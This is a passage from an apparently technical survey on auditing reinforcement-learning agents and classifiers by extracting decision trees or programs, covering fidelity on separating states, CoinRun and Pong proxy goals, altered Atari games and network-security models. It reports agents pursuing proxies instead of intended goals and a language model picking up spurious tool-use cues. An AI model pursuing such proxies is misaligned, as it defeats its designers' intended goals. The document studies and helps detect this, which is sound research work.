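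Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this search during training. Their simpler method stores high-regret levels and trains the agent on them, while a more advanced one, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels. In a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner, all the regret-based methods kept the agent from pursuing the proxy when 1 percent of the training levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed 10 percent. ACCEL could prevent the failure when the starting distribution contained no distinguishing levels, provided its edits could move the cheese.

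An auditor could run the same search against a finished agent and give the resulting levels to the extractor. The search requires a reward that is correct in unusual levels and a good estimate of the best possible return. In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL estimated the best return from the highest score so far in each level, and did worse than ordinary training. The estimates were too low because agents rarely got a high score by chance in the levels that mattered.

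High regret can also mean that a level contains a jump the agent cannot make. The extracted program would describe the policy on the levels where the agent scores worst, and some of the program's tests might reflect missing skills instead of a proxy.

### A protocol for CoinRun

When the designers already have two suspects, they can construct the states they need directly. The following procedure is one way to do it for CoinRun:

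1. **Object list.** Read the positions and speeds of the character, the coin, the end wall and nearby obstacles from the game's memory. Include `coin_x - agent_x`, `coin_y - agent_y` and `end_x - agent_x`, and keep constant features until the table is complete.
2. **Levels.** Generate 300 new levels of different lengths, so that no fixed square can stand in for the end. Make the end wall permeable, as Langosco and colleagues did, and add open ground beyond it.
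3. **Positions.** In each level, put the character on flat ground away from obstacles. Create four versions, with the coin and the end each either ahead of the character (to its right) or behind it. Vary the distances from 1 to 20 squares, to catch an agent that turns back only for a nearby coin.
4. **Queries.** Show the policy each of the 1,200 states. Add up the probabilities of all actions that move the character left, do the same for right, and record the larger. Otherwise the tree may waste tests on the difference between walking right and jumping right.
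5. **Fitting.** Add ordinary states so that the tree can also learn when to jump, but weight the rows so that the constructed states count for about half of the table.

The test uses 300 levels because an agent that made an exception in 1 percent of levels would have about a 5 percent chance of making none in 300. So if all 300 levels give the same direction, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 1 percent. Taking more frames from the same levels would add less information, because neighbouring frames look alike.

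The weighting matters because INTERPRETER, for example, fits its final tree to 100,000 rows. With equal weights, 1,200 constructed states would make up only about 1 percent of the data, and a tree with few leaves might use all its leaves on obstacles.

Each candidate policy predicts a different pattern of directions and a different program:

| Coin | End | Go to the coin | Go to the end | Go right if either is ahead | Always go right |
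|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahead | ahead | right | right | right | right |
| behind | ahead | left | right | right | right |
| ahead | behind | right | left | right | right |
| behind | behind | left | left | left | right |
| **Position tests in the program** | | `coin_x - agent_x` | `end_x - agent_x` | both | none |

The earlier tests with displaced coins and a permeable wall suggest that the original CoinRun agent would produce the results in the last column, and that the program extracted from it would test only for obstacles.

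The first two arrangements, which take 600 queries, are enough to show whether the coin matters when the end is ahead. The strangest arrangement, with the coin ahead and the end behind, places the coin beyond the end of the level. Designers need it only to tell "go to the end" from "go right if either is ahead".

Several features may coincide at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues mention that the agent might be heading for any tall wall that faces left. To separate such a wall from the end of the level, the experimenter could put a similar permeable wall halfway along some levels and list its position as a separate feature.

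### Confusion or preference

A policy's action in an edited state may reflect confusion rather than a preference. Training never rewarded the network for behaving sensibly when a coin is behind the agent, so its output there could be an accident.

Langosco and colleagues tell the difference formally by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that it is pursuing one of a list of possible goals, or that it is following an arbitrary policy with no goal. They could calculate the probability of each in a small grid world. When the goal moved and the agent went competently to its old location, the goal-seeking explanation had a probability of 0.9999. For an agent that had memorised a route and acted at random elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation needs a list of all possible goals with a prior probability for each, and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

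CoinRun allows simpler checks. The experimenter can let the agent play on from each edited state and discard states in which it no longer clears obstacles. Moving an irrelevant object, such as a crate, the same distance as the coin provides a control. If the agent turns back for a displaced crate as often as for a displaced coin, it is responding to the strangeness of the scene. The experimenter can also move the coin away from the end one square at a time and see whether the agent's behaviour changes steadily or breaks down at some point.

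These checks work less well for an agent that always goes right, because going right could be a settled habit or a default response to unfamiliar pictures, and both produce the same actions in the edited states. The difference hardly matters for predicting what the agent will do with a displaced coin, but it would matter for predicting what the agent would do after a little more training.

### Why extract a program at all

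Anyone who can construct separating states can also watch what the agent does in them, so extracting a program is unnecessary if the only question is whether the agent follows the coin or the end. The 1,200 recorded directions are enough to settle that, and fitting a tree to them only adds a chance of error.

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much direct comparison can achieve with language models. The researchers trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running Python code. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind, such as a tag on the factual questions that looked like a reference to a web index. They then gave the trained agent new maths problems, each with and without the tag.

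On a set of school maths problems, the agent's search rate was 40.1 percent with the tag and 0.9 percent without it. For an agent trained without any cue, the difference was only 1.4 points. Accuracy was 83.0 percent with the tag and 84.4 percent without it, so checking the answers alone would hardly have revealed the habit. A tag can go in front of any question, so this test also changes one feature without creating an impossible state.

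A cue could affect how often the agent searched even when it coincided imperfectly with the need to search. Yang and colleagues tested this with another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, by varying the share of training questions with the cue that needed search. At 80 percent, the cue raised the search rate on a harder set of maths problems by 11.7 points, and at 70 percent it had no effect. They trained only one agent per setting, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

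Attaching cues that suggested programming to the maths problems caused little unnecessary use of Python. The agent had barely improved at maths during training, and Yang and colleagues infer that the agent links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. But when they attached the programming cues to the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so the meaning of the cue seems to matter too.

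Yang and colleagues could run these comparisons because they had planted the cues themselves. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't switch it on and off, but a readable program can suggest what to test. Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted a tree from a policy that balances a pole on a cart. The tree tested the cart's position, which should not affect the right action. They suggest that, because every run began near the same place, position and speed were highly correlated and the policy could use either. If so, the policy should do worse when the cart starts elsewhere, which is easy to test.

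*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) followed the same order with a directly trained tree, in a grid world where the goal and the lava stayed in place during training. Reading the tree suggested that the agent had not learned to seek the goal in general, and it then got stuck in test levels where the goal or the lava had moved. Researchers have also used readable programs to look for proxies in modified versions of Pong.

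A program fitted to states where several features coincide can still use the wrong one, so a suspicious condition in the program is only a lead. To check it, the auditor can construct states where that feature differs from the others, query the policy there, add the results to the table and refit the program. The auditor still needs these direct tests, but the program narrows down which ones to run.

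A program can also summarise more tests than a person could take in. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, and a feature may matter in only a few of them. Bastani, Kim and Bastani found such a case in a tree extracted from a model that predicted diabetes. The tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that patients with these diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on lowering their risk. The records fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no earlier visit had a higher risk than those with one.

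Testing each diagnosis across all patients would probably have missed the pattern. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk overall, but −0.098 among patients over 50 with high cholesterol. None of the features in that part of the tree were among the model's 40 most influential.

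## Whether the program stays faithful where the features part

Including separating states in the table gives the extractor a chance to find the right feature, but the finished program may still not use it. Fidelity averaged over all test states is a poor check on this. If q is the share of separating states among the test states, the average is

F = (1 − q) × F_same + q × F_sep.

F_same is the fidelity on states where the coin and the end of the level call for the same action, and F_sep is the fidelity on separating states.

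Suppose q is 1 percent, and the agent heads for the end while the program tests for the coin. If the program matches the agent in every ordinary state, its average fidelity is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 99 percent, even though it is wrong in every separating state. Another program might test the right feature but mistime some jumps, so that it matches the agent in every separating state but only 98 percent of the ordinary ones. Its average fidelity is 98.02 percent, so anyone choosing by that measure will pick the program that tests the wrong feature.

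Because F_same cannot exceed 1, the average does set a minimum for F_sep:

F_sep ≥ 1 − (1 − F)/q.

If separating states make up 1 percent of the test set (q = 1 percent), a program with 99.9 percent average fidelity must match the agent on at least 90 percent of them. With 99 percent average fidelity, it could fail on all of them. Farooq and Iqbal report 97.9 percent for their drone trees, so the trees could fail on every state of any kind that makes up less than 2.1 percent of the test set.

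Researchers should therefore report F_sep separately, along with the number of separating states tested. If q is 1 percent, a test set of 20,000 states contains about 200 separating states. A test set from the original CoinRun levels contains practically none, so the fidelity measured on it is effectively F_same.

F_sep can hide differences too. One example is the corridor agent that goes back for the coin only when the coin is within nine squares. If the coin is at square 10 and the end is at square 40, a program that always heads for the end matches this agent on 70 percent of the squares between them, but on none of those within nine squares of the coin. Calculating F_sep separately for each distance from the coin would reveal the mismatch.

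### What size limits and pruning remove

Limiting a program's size makes it readable but tends to remove rare branches first. When the number of leaves is capped, the scikit-learn routine that INTERPRETER uses makes the split with the largest gain first, and a split's gain is proportional to the number of rows it affects.

Suppose an agent follows the coin, and 7,000 of the table's 10,000 rows have no obstacle nearby. In 100 of these the coin is behind the agent, which turns left, and in the other 6,900 the agent moves right. A test on the coin would sort the 7,000 rows perfectly and reduce the tree's overall impurity by 0.7 × 0.028, or about 0.020. Another 1,000 rows are near obstacles, with jumps and steps mixed 70:30. A test that sorts these reduces the impurity by 0.1 × 0.42, or 0.042, so the tree adds this test first. If the tree reaches its cap before it adds the coin test, it loses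 only 1 percent of fidelity, and a reader will conclude that the agent always goes right.

Choosing programs by reward has a similar effect. INTERPRETER keeps whichever of its ten trees has the highest return in the training environment, where a branch for displaced coins adds nothing to the return. Verma and colleagues' search prefers the program with fewer `if` statements when two programs' lap times are within a second of each other. Programs with and without conditions differed by only 0.04 seconds a lap on their easier training track but by more than six seconds on the harder one, so a search on one track could drop a condition that matters on another.

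A simple safeguard is to recompute F_sep after every cut and undo any cut that lowers it.

### Lost reward is not lost agreement

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured how much reward an agent loses when a small tree replaces its trained network. They compared such trees with SYMPOL, their method for training a tree directly by reinforcement learning.

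SYMPOL starts with a full tree of depth 7, in which every node has a score and a threshold for each feature. When the tree acts, each node tests only its highest-scoring feature and sends the state down one branch. These all-or-nothing choices have no useful gradient, so the learning step adjusts the scores, thresholds and leaf actions as if the choices were smooth. Training also uses a neural critic, which is not part of the final policy. After training, SYMPOL removes only tests whose result is fixed by an earlier test or by the feature's possible range, so the pruning changes no actions. On five control tasks, the resulting trees had 50.5 nodes on average.

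For comparison, Marton and colleagues trained neural networks on the same tasks and used a version of DAgger to fit trees of depth 5 and 8 to them. They then compared the trained model's reward in validation with the final tree's reward in testing. They express the loss as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread, where anything above 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The table gives the rewards, with d in brackets:

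| Task | Network | Imitating tree, depth 5 | Imitating tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL tree, validation → test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 (0.63) | 476 (1.21) | 500 → 500 (0.00) |
| Acrobot | −71 | −97 (0.73) | −75 (0.34) | −79 → −80 (0.10) |
| LunarLander | 256 | −197 (4.78) | −150 (8.16) | −9 → −57 (0.37) |
| MountainCar | 95 | 97 (−2.01) | 96 (−1.17) | 87 → 94 (−1.04) |
| Pendulum | −169 | −1,251 (13.12) | −854 (4.10) | −305 → −323 (0.47) |
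| **Mean d** | | 3.45 | 2.53 | −0.02 |

The losses are uneven across environments. Pendulum accounts for about three quarters of the depth-5 total, and without it the mean would be about 1.0. On MountainCar, the imitating trees did slightly better than the network.

None of these figures measures how often a tree and its network choose the same action. SYMPOL's d on MountainCar is −1.04 even though the same policy is used in validation and testing, so it must reflect variation between the two sets of runs. A program can also keep its agent's reward while often choosing different actions, as the Road Runner tree did.

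The losses also depend on the kind of tree. Marton and colleagues' trees test one feature at a time. Kohler and colleagues' oblique programs can test several features together, and they consistently outscored the PPO networks they imitated on classic control tasks (PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm), so imitation need not lower reward.

### Programs that do better than the network

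Researchers often praise programs for coping with new situations better than the networks they imitate. The best-known example is the racing program of Verma and colleagues. On the two training tracks the network was faster, with laps of 54 seconds and 1:50, compared with 1:02 and 2:39 for the program. The program's steering varied only about a quarter as much. On four tracks that neither had seen, the program always finished and the network always crashed:

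| Unseen track | Network | Program's lap time | Networks trained to drive more cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG Track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:41 | 76% finished |
| E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:52 | 69% finished |
| Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:17 | 100% finished |
| Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:20 | 100% finished |

If the program had chosen the same actions as the network, it would have crashed too. The simulator is not fully deterministic, as the sequel *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference on all four tracks. Verma and colleagues used the network only to guide a search for programs with high reward, so they did not aim for a perfect match. Their program may drive better than the network, but it is poor evidence of what the network does on a new track.

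The last column comes from a later re-examination by Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They suspected that the program coped better because it drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with half the reward for speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track and 4 of 15 the harder one, so the 100 percent figures come from just four networks. Most of the networks that completed their training track also finished the unseen tracks.

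Rajabpour and colleagues also found that networks generalise better when they receive as few inputs as programs do. In Karel, a grid world, they trained simple networks on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells, showing them only the nearby cells and their own last action. On grids of 100 by 100, these networks scored perfectly on four of five tasks. An earlier network that saw the whole grid had scored almost zero on all five. Rajabpour and colleagues explain that fewer inputs leave fewer spurious correlations to learn.

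This explanation is a problem for anyone using a program as evidence about the network. If the program generalises well because its short vocabulary leaves out a misleading feature, the network may still be using that feature, and a reader looking for the proxy won't find it in the program.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of imitation. In this model, the student's error on the true task equals its error in imitating the teacher plus the teacher's own error, adjusted for how the teacher's mistakes correlate with the student's departures from the teacher. A perfect imitator therefore makes all the teacher's mistakes, and a student can beat its teacher only by departing from it where the teacher is wrong. When the teacher is an agent that follows a proxy, it is wrong in the separating states.

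In CoinRun, a faithful program should miss the displaced coins that the agent runs past. If the program collects them, it has not captured what the agent follows.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

A student can fail to match its teacher even when it has enough capacity to do so. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to imitate other classifiers, including some with the same architecture. On simple images of digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99 percent of test images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80 percent even with 50,000 artificial images added to the training data.

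The students did not fully match their teachers even on the images the students were trained on. In one experiment, agreement on these images was 79 percent after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83 percent after 5,000. A perfect match was possible, because the student could have had the same weights as the teacher. Training reached it when the student's starting weights were a mixture of 37.5 percent teacher and 62.5 percent random values, but not when the teacher's share was 25 percent. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, although the choice of data also matters.

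This obstacle does not directly apply to CART, which does not use gradient descent. A large enough tree can fit every row of its table unless two rows have identical features but different actions. In extracted trees, a mismatch is more likely to come from the size limit, the vocabulary or the choice of states.

Stanton and colleagues' method of checking agreement does apply here. Two models can agree often just because both are good at the task. If one is right 75 percent of the time and another 95 percent, they must agree on at least 70 percent of cases, even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students on a different teacher, and often found that those students agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

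A similar control for CoinRun would be a program extracted from a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins. This program would probably match the original agent on ordinary levels almost as well as the agent's own program does. If so, high fidelity on those levels would show only that both agents can play the game.

Later research has mostly confirmed the gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students never fully agreed with their teachers, although on small datasets those that agreed more also gained more from imitation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation in language models between how well students matched their teachers and how well they performed.

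*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) is the largest of these studies, covering more than 4,000 models. One control replaced the teacher's outputs with equal probabilities for every class, and students trained this way were often more accurate than those with a real teacher. When students became substantially more like their teachers, their agreement usually rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety concern, because the student inherits the teacher's errors. But copying errors is useful when the purpose is to find out what the teacher does, and agreement on errors is stronger evidence that the student has copied the teacher than agreement on answers any good model would give.

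### Choosing among equally faithful programs

Many different programs can fit the same table equally well, and policies that behave identically on one task can differ on another. Gross and colleagues tested 100 networks imitating a taxi driver that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Of these, 82 always succeeded and behaved identically. When the researchers took five of the 82 and increased the number of jobs to seven, two always failed, and the other three succeeded with probabilities of 18, 94 and 100 percent.

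Extracted programs can hide similar differences. Suppose the CoinRun agent always goes right, and three programs describe it as going to the coin, going to the end or always going right. The test set consists of 98 percent ordinary states, 1 percent with only the coin behind the agent, and 1 percent with both the coin and the end behind it. Ignoring obstacles, the fidelities are:

| Test states | Go to the coin | Go to the end | Always go right |
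|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin behind, end ahead | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Both behind | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Average** | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The averages are so close that a few mistimed jumps could change their order, whereas the separate rows leave no doubt.

An auditor who doesn't know the proxy can look for such differences by producing a varied set of programs, for example by changing the random seed or the leaf limit, or by removing one feature at a time. The auditor keeps every program whose fidelity on ordinary states is within about a point of the best, searches edited levels for states where these programs disagree, queries the agent there, and computes each program's fidelity on those states alone. If several programs still match the agent equally well, the auditor should report them all instead of only the shortest. The method cannot expose a proxy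 that every program in the set leaves out, for instance because the vocabulary lacks it.

### Making the tree the agent

Training a tree directly, as SYMPOL does, avoids the fidelity problem because the tree is the policy. Deploying an extracted program in place of the network also avoids it. In both cases, the reader learns about the program, not about a neural network trained on the same task.

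A directly trained tree can still expose a weakness in the training environment. If a tree gets full reward in CoinRun without testing the coin's position, the training levels don't require an agent to follow the coin, so a network could also succeed without following it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* found this kind of weakness in its grid world with a fixed goal and fixed lava. A separate test is needed to determine whether a particular network ignores the coin.

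*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for using readable models from the start. It argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model completely could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and a user who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust it. Using a separate explanation also means checking two models for faults instead of one.

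Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the score, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. Rudin suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, citing a list of three rules, based only on age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

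Other critics go further. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists their objections, including a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that human experts' explanations are fallible too, and that the remedy is to limit what an explanation claims and test it within those limits. Reporting F_sep does this for an extracted program. For example, the claim might be limited to the program having matched the agent in 597 of 600 states with a displaced coin.

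Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mainly from structured data with meaningful features, and the results for agents are mixed. In one grid world with lava, SYMPOL's trees scored 0.95 and the neural networks scored 0.76. On LunarLander, the trees scored −57 and the networks scored 241, so designers who need a capable lander would still choose the network. Training a tree also doesn't remove the question of fidelity for an auditor who has to assess a network already in use.

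## What reading programs has revealed so far

In the Atari game Pong, researchers reading a tree found a proxy they had not been looking for. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the other player misses. Final match scores range from −21 to 21. The intended goal is to hit the ball past the opponent.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues used VIPER to extract a decision tree from one of their SCoBots agents, a small neural network that acts on relations between listed objects. In the state they examined, the tree bases its action on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignores the ball. Yet agents of this kind beat the opponent by about 17 points on average.

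The explanation is that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a short delay, so an agent can meet the ball by lining up with the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions in every tenth frame, and found a 99.6 percent correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. They also point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which could make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

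When the opponent was then made invisible but kept playing, agents trained on ordinary Pong played no better than random. This happened to both pixel-based networks and SCoBots. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

To repair the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the object list and trained a new agent. It played well both in ordinary Pong and with the opponent invisible. This shows that an agent can win without information about the opponent, but not what the old agent had followed.

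The vocabulary was adequate here, because the list contained the ball and the opponent as separate objects. The recorded states may not have separated them well enough, though. With a correlation of 0.996, predicting the ball's height from the opponent's gives a typical error of √(1 − 0.996²), or about 9 percent, of the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in a vertical range of 156 pixels, that error is about 4 pixels, a quarter of the paddle's height. The two heights therefore do differ in ordinary play, but usually by so little that noise could determine which one CART picks.

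The correlation may have been lower in the states VIPER recorded, because a skilled agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it. But the opponent falls behind the ball while the ball is moving away from the agent, when the agent's own position matters least.

### Keeping the opponent still

Making the opponent invisible is an imperfect test, because an agent that followed the ball might also fail when a paddle that was always there disappears. A second altered game, LazyEnemy, avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible. The opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball and moves again only after the agent has hit the ball back. The ball and the opponent can therefore be at very different heights while the ball approaches the agent, and these separating states can reveal which of the two the agent follows.

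Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran many kinds of agent on LazyEnemy after training them only on ordinary Pong. DQN and IMPALA are, like PPO, standard training algorithms:

| Player | Input | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | pixels | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | pixels | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | pixels | 9 | 6 |
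| PPO | list of object coordinates | 19 | −20 |
| PPO | maps of where the objects are | 19 | 17 |
| SCoBots tree | relations between objects | 16 | 17 |
| Human beginners | screen | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | none | −21 | −21 |

The agent with object coordinates is the most similar to the network behind the original SCoBots tree. It lost almost every point, which supports what that tree suggested. The SCoBots tree in the table kept its score, although a tree that lined up with the opponent's paddle should have failed. Its score is what we would expect if the opponent had been missing from the tree's object list.

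The results also show that one agent's tree reveals little about another agent. A PPO agent that received the objects as coordinates failed completely, while one that received them as maps was barely affected. IMPALA's agent takes pixels, like those of DQN and PPO, but lost only three points. Agents can evidently succeed at ordinary Pong with or without relying on the opponent. The original tree came from a network that used an object list, so it could only suggest what to test in the pixel agents.

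Even the LazyEnemy scores do not prove that the failing agents follow the opponent, because a low score shows only that an agent misses the ball. A more direct test would record the height of the agent's paddle while the opponent stands still. The paddle should settle near the opponent's height if the agent follows the opponent, but match neither the opponent nor the ball if the agent is merely confused.

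### The program with one test on the opponent

Kohler and colleagues, however, used INTERPRETER to extract a Pong program that scored 15.5 points and used the opponent's height in only one of its six conditional tests. Most of the others use the ball's position or its vertical distance from the agent's paddle. That distance was the most important feature across their small Pong programs.

The program checks the opponent's position only when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half and the agent's paddle is not far above the ball. It then chooses "LEFT" if `Enemy.y` is at most 0.25 and moves the other way if the value is larger. In Atari coordinates, y increases towards the bottom of the screen, and "LEFT" moves this paddle down. So in this branch the program moves down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low. A reader who saw only that the program uses `Enemy.y` might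 wrongly assume that it copies the opponent.

Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in one test and changed nothing else. The edited program did as well as before in ordinary Pong and no longer lost points in LazyEnemy, which shows that the original program's weakness came from that test. Editing the program also takes much less work than removing the opponent from the list and training a new agent.

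But the edit reveals nothing about the oracle. Suppose the oracle followed only the ball. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent are at nearly the same height, so CART could still have chosen `Enemy.y` for this branch. The extracted program would then fail in LazyEnemy while its oracle did not, and the edit would fix a fault that extraction had introduced. Ruling this out would require querying the oracle in states that reach this branch with the opponent and the ball on opposite sides of the 0.25 threshold. The program's score of 15.5 points can't replace this check because it measures reward, not fidelity to the oracle.

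The SCoBots tree and the INTERPRETER program describe two agents for the same game differently. The agents may have learned different strategies, or the two extraction methods may have selected different features that are nearly interchangeable. Comparing the programs cannot show which explanation is right, but querying both oracles in LazyEnemy states could.

### Other altered Atari games

For the 2025 tests, Delfosse and colleagues made about 30 alterations across 17 Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Worse performance in a harder game would be poor evidence that an agent had learned a shortcut, since the agent may just lack the skill.

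A study of 128 people tested whether altered versions of 15 games were harder than the originals. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games.

Each agent's loss is measured as a share of its lead over random play. In Pong, for example, DQN's lead fell from about 40 points to about 6, a loss of 86 percent, while IMPALA lost only 10 percent. But even IMPALA lost more than half of its lead in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel agents generally lost more.

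Delfosse and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human results rule out greater difficulty as a general explanation for the agents' failures, but a network can also fail because it does not recognise what it sees. In Boxing, all six pixel agents scored between 77 and 99 in the original game and between −7 and −1 when the player's character was red. An agent given object coordinates scored 87 in both versions. The pixel agents evidently depended on the character's colour to play at all, but nothing suggests that they were competently pursuing another goal. Their failure looks more like that of the agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down.

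In two other games, the oracles' play fit better with what researchers had learned from reading programs. According to the manual for Seaquest, the player should rescue divers, but the game rewards killing enemies instead. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more reward. Kohler and colleagues found that neither rescue was among the most important features in their programs for these games. They then watched the oracles play, and the oracles fought sharks and monkeys.

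The reward was badly specified in these cases, since the agents did what the game rewarded. Reading the programs was still useful because it showed which behaviour was missing. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the Seaquest program to send the submarine up once it has a diver. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent.

The 2025 tests then removed the enemies from both games. In Kangaroo, the six pixel agents had scored between about 6,200 and 14,300, but each scored less than 100 without monkeys and coconuts. People's average rose from 460 to 2,431, because they could now climb to the joey safely. In Seaquest, PPO's agent fell from 1,836 to 0, while people's average rose from 2,626 to 12,192. Kohler and colleagues had read the programs of different agents, but these failures are what one would expect from those programs.

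In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the game was altered so that all the cars stopped, people's average rose from 18 to 36 crossings, but the DQN agent dropped from 27 to 0. The agent apparently needs moving cars to cross, but the score does not show which feature of the traffic it responds to. An extracted program could suggest candidates, such as the speed or position of a particular car, and researchers could then change them one at a time.

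The agents with SCoBots trees lost less on average than any other kind, and less than 30 percent of their lead in nine of the 15 games. This is partly because some of them scored poorly to begin with. In Breakout, the tree scored 21 before and after a colour change that cut PPO's score from 391 to 4. In Kangaroo, it scored 0 in both versions. Small losses therefore do not show that the trees had learned the intended goal.

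### A tree that followed the wall

In DistShift, a small grid world, an agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree directly on this task. Its average reward was 0.939, compared with 0.951 for a neural network.

The tree tests what lies in the squares near the agent. Marton and colleagues found that it had essentially learned two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which amounts to following the wall, and do not step into lava. It did not test for the goal square, but following the wall led there because the goal never moved.

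When the goal and the lava were moved, the agent got stuck, as reading the tree had suggested it would. A new tree trained on layouts with random positions avoided walls and lava, recognised the goal and walked into it, and solved the altered layouts.

The second tree could test for the goal square, so the goal must have been in the vocabulary, and the first tree omitted it even though it was available. Because the first tree is the agent itself, anything it does not test cannot affect its actions. Reading it was therefore enough to show, without any separating states, that the goal square did not affect what the agent did. The same omission in an extracted tree would prove little.

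The result applies only to SYMPOL's agent. Marton and colleagues report that policies without a readable form also got stuck in the altered layouts, but SYMPOL's tree does not explain why. A neural network might have followed the wall, memorised a sequence of moves, or headed for the corner where the goal used to be.

The flaw in DistShift was also easier to discover than the one in Pong. DistShift was designed to test for misgeneralization, and anyone who knows that its goal never moves might suspect that an agent could ignore it. The Pong researchers learned how the opponent moves only because reading the tree led them to it. Like a CoinRun program that always goes right, the DistShift tree contained no rival goal that a reader could name.

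### Trees for network-security classifiers

The most extensive evidence on what a tree reveals about an existing model comes from classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a method called TRUSTEE that extracts a tree from any such model. It works as follows, with the settings they suggest as a starting point:

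1. Run the model on its training data and record its outputs.
2. Draw a random sample of 30 percent of the data and set part of it aside for checking.
3. Fit a tree to the rest with CART, and find the rows in the checking part where the tree and the model disagree.
4. Add another copy of those rows to the data, so that later samples are more likely to include them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
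6. Prune this tree to the 10 branches that handle the most rows.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are 10 pruned trees, and return the one whose decisions agree most often with those of the others.

TRUSTEE's loop resembles DAgger, but a classifier's outputs do not lead to new states. Every row the method adds is a copy of one already in the data, so it can give more weight to a rare separating case but cannot create one.

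A domain expert then reads the tree and looks for suspicious tests. Jacobs and colleagues did this for several published models and checked what they found on altered or new data. For most of the models they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines how many of the cases assigned to a class belong there with how many of that class's cases were found. A perfect F1 is 1. For Kitsune, which outputs a number instead of a class, they used R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the tree explains. Four cases appear in the main paper:

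| Model and task | What the tree's main tests used | Fidelity | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, VPN traffic | three bytes near the start of the data | 1.00 | altered those bytes | F1 stayed at 0.955 |
| Random forest, Heartbleed attacks | size of the server's largest reply packet | 0.99 | 1,000 new attacks | detected none |
| nPrintML, several kinds of attack | single bits in packet headers | 0.99 | traffic from a university campus | average F1 of 0.28 |
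| Kitsune, Mirai attacks | number of packets in a time window | 0.99 | spread the attack packets out | anomaly scores fell to normal levels |

The first model is trained to recognise traffic that passes through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection. Its input is the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. TRUSTEE's tree had only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, yet it reproduced all of the model's decisions on the test data.

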